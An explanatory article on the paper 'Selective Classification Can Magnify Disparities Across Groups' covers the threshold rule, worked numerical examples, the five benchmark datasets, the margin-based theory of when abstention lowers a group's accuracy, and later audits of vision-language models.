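# "Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups" (Jones, Sagawa, Koh, Kumar and Liang, ICLR 2021)

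## What is selective classification, and why measure it group by group?

Selective classification lets a machine-learning classifier decline to answer. A classifier assigns each input to one of a few categories, for example an X-ray to "disease" or "no disease". A selective classifier abstains when its confidence in its answer is low, and the case goes elsewhere, usually to a person. The idea goes back to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) adopted the present name for what researchers had called classification with a reject option. The method suits settings where a mistake can do serious harm and a referral is little trouble, and medicine is the usual example.

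The benefit of abstaining is higher accuracy on the inputs the model answers. Erik Jones, Shiori Sagawa, Pang Wei Koh, Ananya Kumar and Percy Liang of Stanford University studied which groups receive that benefit in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. Across five datasets of images and text, they found that more abstention raised average accuracy but could widen the accuracy gap between groups, and that accuracy fell for some groups. They posted the paper in October 2020. Jones gave a spotlight talk on it at "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!", a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2020, and the paper was published at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, in 2021.

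### The chest drain

The paper's motivating case is pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. In a collection of hospital X-rays, many patients with an effusion therefore have a drain, and most patients without an effusion do not. A model can score well on such a collection by detecting the tube, but it will do badly on patients for whom the presence or absence of a tube is misleading. These include patients with an untreated effusion, whom a doctor would most want the model to find.

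The link between drain and effusion is a spurious correlation, meaning a link between the label and some other feature that holds in most of the data but fails for some groups. Combining the label (effusion or no effusion) with the feature (drain or no drain) gives four groups. Relying on the drain to predict effusion works for patients who have both or neither, but fails for those who have only one. The "worst group" is the one with the lowest accuracy when the model answers every input.

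The best evidence that models do this concerns a different disease. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a model for pneumothorax, or air around the lung, which doctors also treat with a drain. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The model's AUC, the chance that it scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, the overall AUC was still a respectable 0.87. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports the same shortcut in pneumothorax classifiers on two public X-ray collections, and attributes a large part of a performance gap between male and female patients to it.

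For effusion, Jones and colleagues subsampled the public CheXpert collection of X-rays so that the label for a medical device agreed with the label for effusion in 90% of images. Their experiment therefore tests abstention when a strong shortcut is present, but it does not estimate how common such shortcuts are in hospitals.

### The threshold rule and its measures

A selective classifier produces a prediction and a confidence score. It returns the prediction if the confidence is at least a threshold τ, which the user picks, and otherwise abstains. A companion post on the Stanford AI Lab blog gives the example of an X-ray that the model wrongly labels negative with a confidence of 0.7. With a threshold of 0.8, the model abstains and a doctor makes the diagnosis, but with a threshold of 0.6, it returns the wrong label.

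At any given threshold two numbers describe the outcome:

- Coverage is the number of inputs answered, divided by the number of all inputs. At full coverage the model never abstains.
- Selective accuracy is the number of inputs answered correctly, divided by the number answered.

(In conformal prediction, a neighbouring method in which a model outputs a set of candidate labels, "coverage" means how often the set contains the true one. The two uses are unrelated.)

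Raising the threshold lowers coverage. Plotting selective accuracy against coverage for every threshold gives the accuracy-coverage curve, which people usually read from right to left, starting at full coverage. If the confidence score is useful, selective accuracy rises as coverage falls. For example, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, cut an image classifier's error rate from about 6.5% to about 1% by letting it abstain, while it still classified more than 78% of the images.

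Selective accuracy also has an upper limit at each coverage, which a model reaches if its confidence score ranks every right answer above every wrong one. If the model's accuracy at full coverage is *a*, the limit is 100% at any coverage *c* up to *a*, and *a*/*c* beyond that point, because every further answer is wrong. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use this limit as the benchmark for real systems, which fall below it. One cause of the shortfall is a confidence score that ranks some wrong answers above right ones.

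Group coverage and group accuracy are the same two quantities computed within one group, with the same threshold for everyone. Judging how well a model works for a group requires both. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, warn that a group's error rate can look low only because the model abstained on most of that group. In their tests on bird photographs, they set the threshold so that each model answered about 80% of images overall. With one common confidence score, coverage of the group answered least often was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall figure, depending on the model.

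### Two confidence scores

Jones and colleagues mainly used softmax response. The last layer of a neural network classifier usually turns its raw outputs into probabilities, one for each class, which add up to 1; this step is the softmax. Softmax response takes the probability *p* of the predicted class as the measure of confidence. The paper rescales it:

c = ½ log(p / (1 − p))

With two classes, the predicted class has a probability of at least 0.5, so the scale starts at c = 0. At p = 0.9, c is about 1.10. The rescaling keeps inputs in the same order of confidence, so it doesn't change the accuracy-coverage curve. But it spreads out probabilities close to 1. For example, 0.99 and 0.999 become about 2.30 and 3.45, which makes it much easier to see how confidence varies among the inputs a model is surest about.

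The other score is Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* as a way to estimate a network's uncertainty with little computation. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units, normally only during training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on afterward and runs the same input through the network several times. If the output barely changes, the prediction depends little on which units were active, and confidence is high. Jones and colleagues ran each input ten times and set c = 1/s, where *s* is the spread of the ten outputs. Monte Carlo dropout is more elaborate than softmax response but not necessarily better. Geifman and El-Yaniv found the two nearly identical on two small-image datasets, but at 60% coverage on ImageNet, a much larger collection, softmax response had 10% error and Monte Carlo dropout had more than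 20%.

The network that makes the predictions also produces both scores. If it has learned to treat the tube as a sign of the disease, it may well predict "no effusion" with high confidence for an untreated patient.

### Why abstention looked like a remedy

Abstention can widen the accuracy gaps between groups, though there was a decent argument that it would narrow them. Abstaining reliably raises average accuracy, so it must remove wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. Wrong answers are concentrated in the worst group, so that group should lose the largest share of its errors, and its accuracy should rise faster than the average. Jones et al. give this argument in their blog post and note that it requires a confidence score with no bias between groups.

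A hypothetical example shows what happens when the condition fails. Of 1,000 patients, 900 belong to a majority group for whom the shortcut works, and 100 belong to a minority group for whom it mostly does not.

| | Majority (900) | Minority (100) | Everyone (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full coverage: right / wrong | 855 / 45 | 40 / 60 | 895 / 105 |
| Accuracy at full coverage | 95% | 40% | 89.5% |
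| After abstention: right / wrong | 720 / 9 | 10 / 30 | 730 / 39 |
| Coverage after abstention | 81% | 40% | 76.9% |
| Selective accuracy | 98.8% | 25% | 94.9% |

Average accuracy rises by more than five points, while accuracy for the minority falls from 40% to 25%. The premise of the hopeful argument is true, since the minority makes up a tenth of the patients but 57% of the errors. Overall, abstention removes 63% of the wrong answers and only 18% of the right ones. If those rates had applied in both groups, the minority would have kept about 33 right answers and 22 wrong ones, for an accuracy of about 59%. Instead it loses 30 of its 40 right answers and only 30 of its 60 wrong ones. Within this group, using the confidence score is worse than abstaining at random, which would leave accuracy at about 40% on average. The model was originally right about 40 minority patients and still answers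 for 40, so a perfect confidence ranking would have given 100% accuracy.

None of this is visible in the average, because the minority supplies only 40 of the 769 answers.

The model also answers less often for the minority, referring 60% of its members elsewhere, compared with 19% of the majority. A referral may be better than the model's answer if a specialist looks at the case promptly, but worse if it means a long wait. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) makes the related point that deferring to humans is far from a neutral fix when a model's uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups.

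### When the population changes

So far the mix of patients has stayed fixed, but in practice it often changes between training and use. In *WILDS*, a collection of benchmark datasets, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) call this change subpopulation shift if the groups in use all appeared in training and only their proportions differ, while each group itself stays the same. For example, an X-ray model might be trained on a ward where most effusion patients already have drains, then used in an emergency department where hardly anyone does.

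Group coverage and group accuracy are enough to work out what happens then. Let π_g be the new share of group *g*, C_g its coverage and A_g its selective accuracy at the chosen threshold. The new average selective accuracy is

A = Σ π_g C_g A_g / Σ π_g C_g

Each group is weighted by its share of the data times its coverage, which is proportional to the number of answers it receives. At full coverage, every C_g is 1, so the formula reduces to an average weighted by group share.

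If the proportions in the invented example were reversed, to 10% majority and 90% minority, accuracy at full coverage would be 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 40% = 45.5%. With abstention, the model answers for 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.441 of all patients, and answers correctly for 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.17 of them all. Its accuracy on the patients it answers for is therefore 0.17 / 0.441, or about 38.5%. Abstention now lowers average accuracy by seven percentage points, even though the model and the threshold are the same as before.

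| Minority share | Accuracy at full coverage | Selective accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89.5% | 94.9% | 76.9% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 74.4% | 60.5% |
| 90% | 45.5% | 38.5% | 44.1% |

The break-even point is a minority share of about 77%. Below it, someone who looked only at average accuracy would think abstention helps, even though minority accuracy is 25% in every row.

When the proportions of the groups shift, the change in average error depends on how far they shift, how much the groups' error rates differ, and whether the shift is towards the groups with more errors (*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, 2026). With two groups at full coverage, the drop in accuracy is the rise in the minority share multiplied by the accuracy gap between the groups. Here the minority share rises by 0.8 and the gap is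 55 points, so accuracy drops by 44 points, from 89.5% to 45.5%. Abstention widens the gap to almost 74 points, which makes the system's accuracy more sensitive to a change in who its users are.

Worst-group accuracy measures robustness as well as fairness. Whatever the mix of groups, average accuracy can't be lower than the accuracy of the worst group, and it equals that accuracy when the whole population comes from that group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use this fact to show that, for models that always answer, the worst expected loss over every possible mix of groups equals the loss of the worst group. The same holds for selective accuracy at a fixed threshold, but the worst group is then the one with the lowest accuracy after abstention, which need not be the one with the lowest accuracy at full coverage. A hospital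 that is unsure who its future patients will be would therefore have reason to check worst-group accuracy even if it had no view on fairness. When the groups are demographic, maximising the worst group's performance is also the same objective as minimax fairness, which aims to make the worst-off group as well off as possible (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Change is Hard*).

Worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy only for mixes of groups that someone has defined. In the pneumothorax study, for example, the test set had no labels for chest drains until a radiologist added them.

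## What happened to each group when the models abstained more?

Jones and colleagues trained a model on each of five datasets, raised the confidence threshold, and tracked accuracy within each group. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. Worst-group accuracy fell on one, was mixed on three, and rose slowly on the last.

### Five datasets with a known shortcut

Jones et al. chose datasets in which models were already known to rely on a spurious correlation. Each dataset has four groups, except MultiNLI, which has six because it has three labels.

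| Dataset | Label to predict | Spurious attribute | Smallest training group | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (celebrity photos) | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 1,387 of 162,770 | ResNet-50 |
| Waterbirds (bird photos) | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 56 of 4,795 | ResNet-50 |
| CheXpert-device (chest X-rays) | Pleural effusion or none | Medical device or none | 5,467 of 112,100 | DenseNet-121 |
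| CivilComments (online comments) | Toxic or not | Mention of a Christian identity | 2,446 of 269,038 | BERT |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Entailment, neutral or contradiction | Negation words | 1,521 of 206,175 | BERT |

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by combining photographs of birds with photographs of landscapes, so that waterbirds usually appear over water and landbirds over land. The smallest group is the 56 waterbirds on land. In CelebA, the smallest group is blond men. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The crowd workers who wrote the sentences often used words such as "never" and "nothing" to produce a contradiction, so a model can score well by looking for those words. A model that does this tends to fail on pairs where the second sentence contains a negation but follows from the first.

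Jones et al. used two image networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and a language model, BERT, all common choices in 2020. Standard training minimises the average loss over the training data, so it gives little weight to a group of 56 photographs. After training the models this way, they applied the same threshold to every group, as in the earlier examples.

For three of the datasets, Jones and colleagues reused training settings from Sagawa and colleagues, whose results roughly indicate how accurate the models were before they abstained. In those results, average accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds, 94.8% on CelebA and 82.5% on MultiNLI, while worst-group accuracy was 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7%. Worst-group accuracy is sensitive to training choices that affect the average much less. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early on Waterbirds, average accuracy fell to 93.8% and worst-group accuracy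 to 6.7%.

The choice of datasets and groups limits how far the results generalise. All five datasets contain a shortcut that researchers already knew about, so one would expect problems in them. The groups were also fixed in advance, so these experiments would not show whether abstention also hurt, say, people photographed in poor light.

### Worst-group accuracy fell, wavered or lagged

The harm was clearest on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy fell as the model abstained more, even though average accuracy rose. Within that group, the model's most confident answers were more likely to be wrong than the rest.

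On Waterbirds, CheXpert-device and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. According to the authors' post on the Stanford AI Lab blog, the gain never exceeded 10 points until coverage was so low that the estimates became noisy. The post also reports no appreciable improvement for patients who have an effusion but no chest drain, the group that motivated the paper.

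MultiNLI was the most favourable case because worst-group accuracy kept rising, though slowly. At half coverage, it had risen from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's accuracy had risen from 77% to 95%. Abstention therefore helped both groups but widened the gap between them from 12 points to 20. Worst-group accuracy did not reach 80% until coverage was very low.

The low-coverage (left) end of these curves deserves little weight. The Waterbirds test set contains 642 waterbirds on land. If the model answers a tenth of them, the group's accuracy is based on about 64 photographs, and a measured accuracy of 60% is compatible with a true value from about 48% to 72%. The evidence of harm comes from the higher coverages, which a practical system would also be likely to use.

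Jones and colleagues repeated the experiments with Monte Carlo dropout in place of softmax response, the confidence score used for these results, and found similar behaviour. With both scores, the models were disproportionately overconfident on wrong answers from the worst groups. The problem is therefore not specific to softmax response, but it could still come from a weakness the two scores share, since both take their confidence from the same trained network.

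### How well should abstention have worked?

The worst group might improve slowly because the confidence score is bad. But it also starts with more errors, so it might improve more slowly than other groups even if the method of abstaining treated all groups alike. To separate the two explanations, Jones et al. compared each real classifier with two hypothetical ones, the group-agnostic reference and the Robin Hood reference. At each threshold, both give the same total numbers of right and wrong answers as the real classifier, so they have the same coverage and average accuracy. The three classifiers differ only in which groups those answers come from.

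The group-agnostic reference spreads the answers over groups at random. The invented example of 900 majority and 100 minority patients already used this calculation. The real classifier kept *r* = 730/895 = 81.6% of all right answers and *w* = 39/105 = 37.1% of all wrong ones. Applying both shares to the minority's answers gave an accuracy of about 59% for that group.

In general, a group with accuracy *A* at full coverage has this accuracy under the reference:

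A′ = A·r / (A·r + (1 − A)·w)

In the formula, abstaining multiplies every group's ratio of right to wrong answers by the same number, *r*/*w*, which is about 2.2 in the example. Average accuracy rises only if *r* is larger than *w*, and in that case the accuracy of every group rises too (unless it is already 0% or 100%). So when the average improves but a group gets worse, as on CelebA, the confidence score must be separating right from wrong answers less well inside that group, because the group's high starting error can't fully explain the result.

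The more ambitious Robin Hood reference uses abstentions to raise the accuracy of the worst group first, until it matches that of the other groups. In the example, average accuracy has to stay at 94.9%, so the best possible outcome is about 95% for both groups. One way to reach it is to answer for 40 minority patients, 38 correctly and 2 wrongly, and for 729 majority patients, 692 correctly and 37 wrongly.

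| | Majority: right / wrong | Majority accuracy | Minority: right / wrong | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real classifier | 720 / 9 | 99% | 10 / 30 | 25% |
| Group-agnostic reference | 697.4 / 16.7 | 98% | 32.6 / 22.3 | 59% |
| Robin Hood reference | 692 / 37 | 95% | 38 / 2 | 95% |

Both references serve as standards for comparison. Nobody could deploy them, since both require knowing which answers are right, and Robin Hood also requires knowing each patient's group. The group-agnostic reference is fairly lenient. In the example, it leaves a 38-point gap between the groups and answers for only 55% of the minority, against 79% of the majority.

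On the worst groups, the real classifiers were less accurate than even the group-agnostic reference, and further below the Robin Hood reference. These groups were therefore not simply slower to benefit from abstention. On MultiNLI, as coverage fell from full to half, the ratio of right to wrong answers grew about 5.7-fold in the next-worst group but only 1.6-fold in the worst. Under the group-agnostic reference, both ratios would have grown by the same factor.

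### Does it still happen in newer models?

The evidence from 2026 is mixed, and it depends heavily on the dataset.

Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, found that letting a small relative of BERT abstain on 30% of comments cut its overall error in detecting toxicity from 5.35% to 0.75%. Without abstention, the model made more errors on comments mentioning women, men or white people than on comments mentioning no identity. Abstaining almost closed this gap for comments mentioning women or men, but only narrowed it from about 20 percentage points to 11 for comments mentioning white people. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested small language models on multiple-choice questions. They report that when the mix of groups shifted,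 a threshold set to keep average error within a budget failed to do so in up to 47% of trials. They did not measure whether abstaining lowered any group's accuracy.

The closest follow-up to the 2021 experiments is an audit by Sahoo and colleagues. They tested three vision-language models, which learn from captioned images: OpenAI's CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on the public LAION collection, and SigLIP. These models classify a photograph by comparing it with a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and picking the best match. The models were frozen, meaning they were not trained further on the test datasets, so any reliance on backgrounds comes from their original training. The 2021 networks, by contrast, had learned from skewed training sets such as Waterbirds.

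The audit's standard measure of confidence is the logit gap, the difference between the two highest logits (the raw scores for each class). With two classes, the logit gap ranks images in the same order as softmax response, so the Waterbirds results are comparable with those of Jones et al.

Sahoo and colleagues described the classes in two ways. One used the names of 200 bird species and pooled the results into waterbirds and landbirds. The other used only the words "waterbird" and "landbird", which made the classifiers less accurate. OpenAI CLIP, for instance, classified 84.5% of photographs correctly with species names and 70.6% with the two class names. The table gives the percentage worst-group error on Waterbirds at three target coverages, with overall error in brackets.

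| Model and prompts | 90% coverage | 80% coverage | 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, species | 30.6 (12.6) | 28.1 (9.8) | 24.0 (6.9) |
| LAION CLIP, species | 30.0 (10.0) | 25.7 (7.3) | 21.4 (5.0) |
| SigLIP, species | 6.7 (2.8) | 5.3 (1.5) | 3.5 (0.7) |
| OpenAI CLIP, two classes | 57.2 (27.9) | 58.9 (26.0) | 60.8 (24.6) |
| LAION CLIP, two classes | 73.0 (37.2) | 76.7 (36.2) | 78.6 (34.7) |
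| SigLIP, two classes | 51.2 (14.6) | 52.3 (12.2) | 52.7 (10.3) |

With species names, abstaining reduced both overall and worst-group error. With the two class names, overall error still fell, but worst-group error rose in all three models. The rise for SigLIP is small and may be due to chance. In every case where error rose, the model was already wrong on more than half of the worst group, and 50% error is also a threshold in a theorem in the 2021 paper.

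Even where abstention lowered the worst group's error, it usually did so by less than the group-agnostic reference. For OpenAI CLIP with species names at 80% coverage, worst-group error was 28.1%, compared with 22.7% under the reference. Worst-group error was clearly above the reference in five of the six combinations of model and prompts.

The audit also included NICO++, a collection of photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings, such as grass, rock and dim light. No model's error in its worst setting was clearly above the reference. For OpenAI CLIP, error in the worst setting fell from 18.0% at 90% coverage to 6.6% at 70%, and the gap between that error and overall error shrank from 6.6 points to 2.8. A likely reason is that the same six settings recur across the object categories, so a grassy background gives little information about which object is in the picture. If so, the harm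 in the 2021 paper occurs in datasets where the background (or the chest drain, or the negation word) is associated with a particular answer, not in every dataset where groups differ.

An experiment with altered photographs supports this reading. Sahoo and colleagues kept each bird at the same size and position and replaced its background with another of either the same type or the other type. For OpenAI CLIP with species names, switching to the other type moved the logit gap 1.67 times as much as switching within the same type. The ratio was 1.56 for LAION CLIP and 1.39 for SigLIP. The logit gap therefore partly measures whether the bird and background match. A waterbird on land can get low confidence when the model classifies it correctly and high confidence when the model calls it a landbird. Pasted images can have artefacts, so the exact ratios matter less than the fact that all three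 are above 1.

### Would a different confidence score help?

Sahoo and colleagues also tried the maximum logit, the highest logit without the runner-up subtracted. It reflects how strongly an image matches its best description. With this score, the background had less influence on which images the models classified.

On Waterbirds, it made abstention more even. With species names at 80% coverage, it cut the coverage shortfall of the group the models answered least often from 13–22 percentage points to 4–6. Overall error rose by 1.5 to 2.3 points, and worst-group error did not clearly change. With the two class names, it also reduced worst-group error by 5 to 8.5 points, depending on the model, but that error remained near or above 50%.

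On NICO++, the same switch raised error in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points and overall error by about 4 points, and it did little to improve coverage. For OpenAI CLIP, the shortfall in coverage did not shrink at all.

Another simple way to even out coverage is to mix random numbers into the confidence score. Purely random abstention treats all groups alike, but it no longer makes the remaining predictions more accurate. A new score is therefore useful only if it evens out coverage with less loss of accuracy than adding noise. The maximum logit met this standard on Waterbirds for all three models in the main experiments. It did not meet it on NICO++ for OpenAI CLIP, where adding noise to the logit gap did at least as well on both accuracy and evenness of coverage.

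Neither score was clearly better with larger models either. With a bigger version of OpenAI CLIP and species names, the maximum logit again made coverage on Waterbirds more even, but this time it raised worst-group error by 7.4 points. Someone choosing between the two scores would need to test both on labelled examples from each group. The audit offers little guidance for groups of people, since all of its groups are combinations of birds and backgrounds or settings for photographs.

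## Why can abstaining make a group's accuracy fall?

Abstaining lowers a group's accuracy when it removes a larger share of the group's right answers than of its wrong ones. Jones and colleagues analysed when this happens, using a quantity called the margin. Their main result is that, for a broad family of symmetric margin distributions, a group's accuracy rises with the threshold if it is at least 50% at full coverage, and falls if it starts below 50%.

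### From margins to accuracy

The margin of an input is the model's confidence if its answer is right, and the negative of that confidence if its answer is wrong. A wrong answer with a confidence of 2, for example, has a margin of −2, so the most confident mistakes have the most negative margins.

Let F(t) be the share of a group's inputs with a margin of *t* or less, and let f(t) be the density, meaning the rate at which F rises at *t*. At a threshold τ, the model abstains on every input with a margin between −τ and τ. The remaining right answers have margins of at least τ and make up 1 − F(τ) of the group. The remaining wrong answers have margins of −τ or less and make up F(−τ). Group accuracy is therefore

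A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ))

and the denominator is group coverage. At τ = 0 the formula gives 1 − F(0), the accuracy at full coverage.

A slightly higher threshold removes the right answers with margins just above τ and the wrong answers with margins just below −τ. Accuracy rises or stays level if

f(−τ) / F(−τ) ≥ f(τ) / (1 − F(τ))

The left side is the rate at which wrong answers disappear, as a proportion of those remaining. The right side is the same rate for correct answers. The curve rises all the way only if the inequality holds at every threshold.

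Two invented groups show both outcomes. Their margins follow Gaussian distributions (bell curves) with a standard deviation of 1.

| Mean margin | Accuracy at full coverage | Accuracy at threshold 1 | Coverage at threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 82% | 38% |

In the group with a mean of −0.25, raising the threshold from 1 to 1.01 would remove about 1.7% of the remaining right answers but only 1.3% of the remaining wrong ones.

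An equivalent test doesn't require densities. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves that selective accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if and only if there are no "inversion zones", which are bands of confidence where answers are more accurate than the answers above the band. In the −0.25 group, for example, answers with a confidence between 0 and 1 are 44% accurate, while those above 1 are 32% accurate. The test works for any shape of distribution, so a hospital could run it on labelled X-rays from a single group. But it doesn't explain why a group would have an inversion zone.

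### Why 50% matters

Jones and colleagues answered that question for left-log-concave margin distributions, in which the logarithm of F is concave to the left of the mean. Equivalently, f(t)/F(t) never increases as t rises towards the mean. Informally, the left tail must thin out quickly. Gaussian and uniform distributions qualify, and so does an even mixture of two Gaussians with equal spread, which can have two peaks. Heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values stay fairly common, generally do not.

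Suppose a margin distribution is left-log-concave and symmetric about its mean. Raising the threshold then never lowers accuracy if A(0), the accuracy at threshold zero, is at least 50%, and never increases it if A(0) is below 50% (Proposition 1).

The proof is short. Write q(t) for f(t)/F(t), and suppose the mean μ is zero or more, which for a symmetric distribution corresponds to an accuracy of at least 50%. The rising test then has two cases:

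- If τ is at least μ, symmetry turns the right side of the test into q(2μ − τ). Both −τ and 2μ − τ are at or below the mean, and −τ is at least as far to the left, so q(−τ) is at least as large.
- If τ is below μ, then q(−τ) is at least q(τ), again because −τ is further left. At least half of the margins are above τ, so 1 − F(τ) is at least F(τ), and q(τ) is at least f(τ)/(1 − F(τ)).

If the mean is negative, swapping the right and wrong answers changes the sign of every margin and makes the mean positive. The same argument then shows that the share of originally wrong answers never falls.

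Intuitively, when the mean margin is negative, the distribution is centred among the mistakes, and the mistakes extend further from zero than the correct answers do. Abstaining removes the answers closest to zero, so mistakes make up a growing share of those that remain.

With two classes, an accuracy below 50% means the model would do better on the group if all its answers were reversed. A misleading shortcut can easily push accuracy that low, but difficulty alone rarely would. CelebA fits the rule, since the worst group's accuracy was about 41% in earlier tests of the same training settings and fell with abstention. The cases of rising error in the 2026 audit of vision-language models fit it too.

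For the first small increase in the threshold, the 50% rule doesn't depend on symmetry or log-concavity at all. Differentiating A(τ) at zero gives

A′(0) = f(0) × (2A(0) − 1)

Therefore, as the threshold rises from zero, the accuracy of any group with a smooth margin distribution and some margins near zero at first rises if it started above 50% and falls if it started below. The assumptions about the distribution's shape are needed to extend this result to higher thresholds.

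### Skewed margins

Real margin distributions are rarely symmetric. Proposition 2 covers some of the others by starting with a symmetric density and tilting it to one side:

f(t) = 2 h(t − μ) G(α(t − μ))

Here *h* is a density symmetric about zero, G is the cumulative distribution of a variable that is also symmetric about zero, and α sets the skew. A positive α moves weight towards high margins, a negative α moves it towards low ones, and α = 0 gives no skew.

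By the proposition, if accuracy rises for the symmetric distribution as the model abstains more, it also rises for every positive α, because positive skew spreads correct predictions toward higher confidence and thins the tail of confident mistakes. If accuracy falls for the symmetric distribution, it also falls for every negative α.

Neither proposition covers groups that start above 50% accuracy but skew to the left. Two of the paper's worst groups are of this kind, with skewness of −0.30 on Waterbirds and −0.33 on CheXpert-device, so the propositions don't explain why accuracy in those groups rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

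Left skew can produce that pattern. In one example, no margin in a group exceeds 1 and lower margins become exponentially rarer, with F(t) = e^(t − 1) for *t* up to 1. This distribution is left-log-concave but not symmetric.

| Threshold | Group accuracy | Group coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 65% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 62% |
| 0.75 | 56% | 39% |
| 0.9 | 39% | 24% |

As the threshold approaches 1, almost no correct answers remain, while some mistakes have much higher confidence. The skewness in this example is −2, far stronger than on Waterbirds or CheXpert-device, so the example doesn't establish that skew caused the accuracy drops on those datasets. It does show that symmetry matters to the 50% rule. The paper's companion post on the Stanford AI Lab blog states the rule for left-log-concave distributions without mentioning symmetry, and in that form the rule is false.

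The example also shows that groups with the same accuracy at full coverage can have different curves. A Gaussian group with the same starting accuracy of 63% and the same standard deviation would be about 73% accurate at a threshold of 0.9, compared with 39% in this example.

### Why gaps can widen when every group improves

A group with accuracy just above 50% gains little from abstention at first, because 2A(0) − 1 is close to zero. For example, if two groups have Gaussian margins with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0.1 and 1, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 increases accuracy from 54% to 58% in the first group and from 84% to 96% in the second. The gap between them grows from 30 points to 38.

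Even when the gap narrows, it may narrow much less than it would under the group-agnostic reference, which spreads the same right and wrong answers over groups at random. Suppose the worst group makes up 10% of the data and has a mean margin of 0.5, while the rest of the data has a mean of 1.5, again with a standard deviation of 1. At threshold 1, worst-group accuracy rises from 69% to 82%. Under the reference, it would reach about 92%.

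| Share of answers kept at threshold 1 | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Worst group | 45% | 22% |
| Everyone else | 74% | 9% |
| Whole population | 72% | 13% |

Proposition 4 shows that if the worst group's margin distribution is a copy of everyone else's shifted to the left, and the density is log-concave, the worst group always keeps a smaller share of its right answers and a larger share of its wrong ones. Log-concavity is a stronger condition than left-log-concavity and makes both tails thin out quickly. The shift puts the worst group's mistakes in a thicker part of the curve, where a given rise in the threshold removes a smaller proportion of them, and its right answers in a thinner part, where the same rise removes a larger proportion. The worst group therefore can't be more accurate than the group-agnostic reference at any threshold. Jones and colleagues use this result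 to help explain the results on CheXpert-device, where the worst group's margins were roughly a shifted copy of the average.

For distributions that are not shifted copies, Proposition 3 gives a condition that a worst group must meet if it is to do at least as well as the reference at every threshold. It assumes that both the worst group and the whole population have accuracies above 50% at full coverage, and that neither is perfect:

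f_worst(0) / f_all(0) ≥ (1 − A_worst(0)) / (1 − A_all(0))

The left side compares how common margins near zero are, and the right side compares error rates. When the threshold first rises above zero, each group loses answers in proportion to its density at zero, and about half of those answers are wrong. The reference removes the same proportion of errors from every group, so a group with more errors has to lose more answers to match it. In the example, the worst group has 3.4 times the average error rate but only 2.3 times the average density at zero, so it falls below the reference immediately.

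The condition is necessary but not sufficient. It depends only on what happens near a threshold of zero, so a group could meet it and still fall below the reference at higher thresholds.

Corollary 1 applies the condition to worst-group and average margins whose distributions have the same log-concave shape, apart from a shift and a change of scale. The worst group can then match the reference only if its margins are less spread out than the average margins. The next table shows the running example with different spreads. The worst group's mean changes with the spread to keep its full-coverage accuracy at 69%, and each threshold is set to give a selective accuracy of 82% and a coverage of 38%.

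| Standard deviation of worst group's margins | Threshold | Worst-group accuracy | Group-agnostic reference | Coverage of everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 82% | 92% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 82% | 87% | 86% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 82% | 80% | 95% |

Halving the spread isn't enough for the worst group to beat the reference. The group does so only in the last row, where its margins are so close to zero that the model abstains on 62% of the group and only 5% of everyone else. Doing well by this standard can therefore mean that the model abstains on most of a group.

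Jones and colleagues also simulated mixtures of Gaussian margins and found that worst groups rarely met the condition in Proposition 3. Because the margins were simulated, this result doesn't show how often real models would meet the condition.

### Where the margins come from

None of these propositions explains why training would produce such margins. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) gives a partial explanation for a linear classifier on Gaussian data. Standard training typically puts positive weight on the spurious feature, which raises error in the groups where that feature predicts the wrong label. The analysis assumes the spurious correlation is so strong that those groups never appear in the training data.

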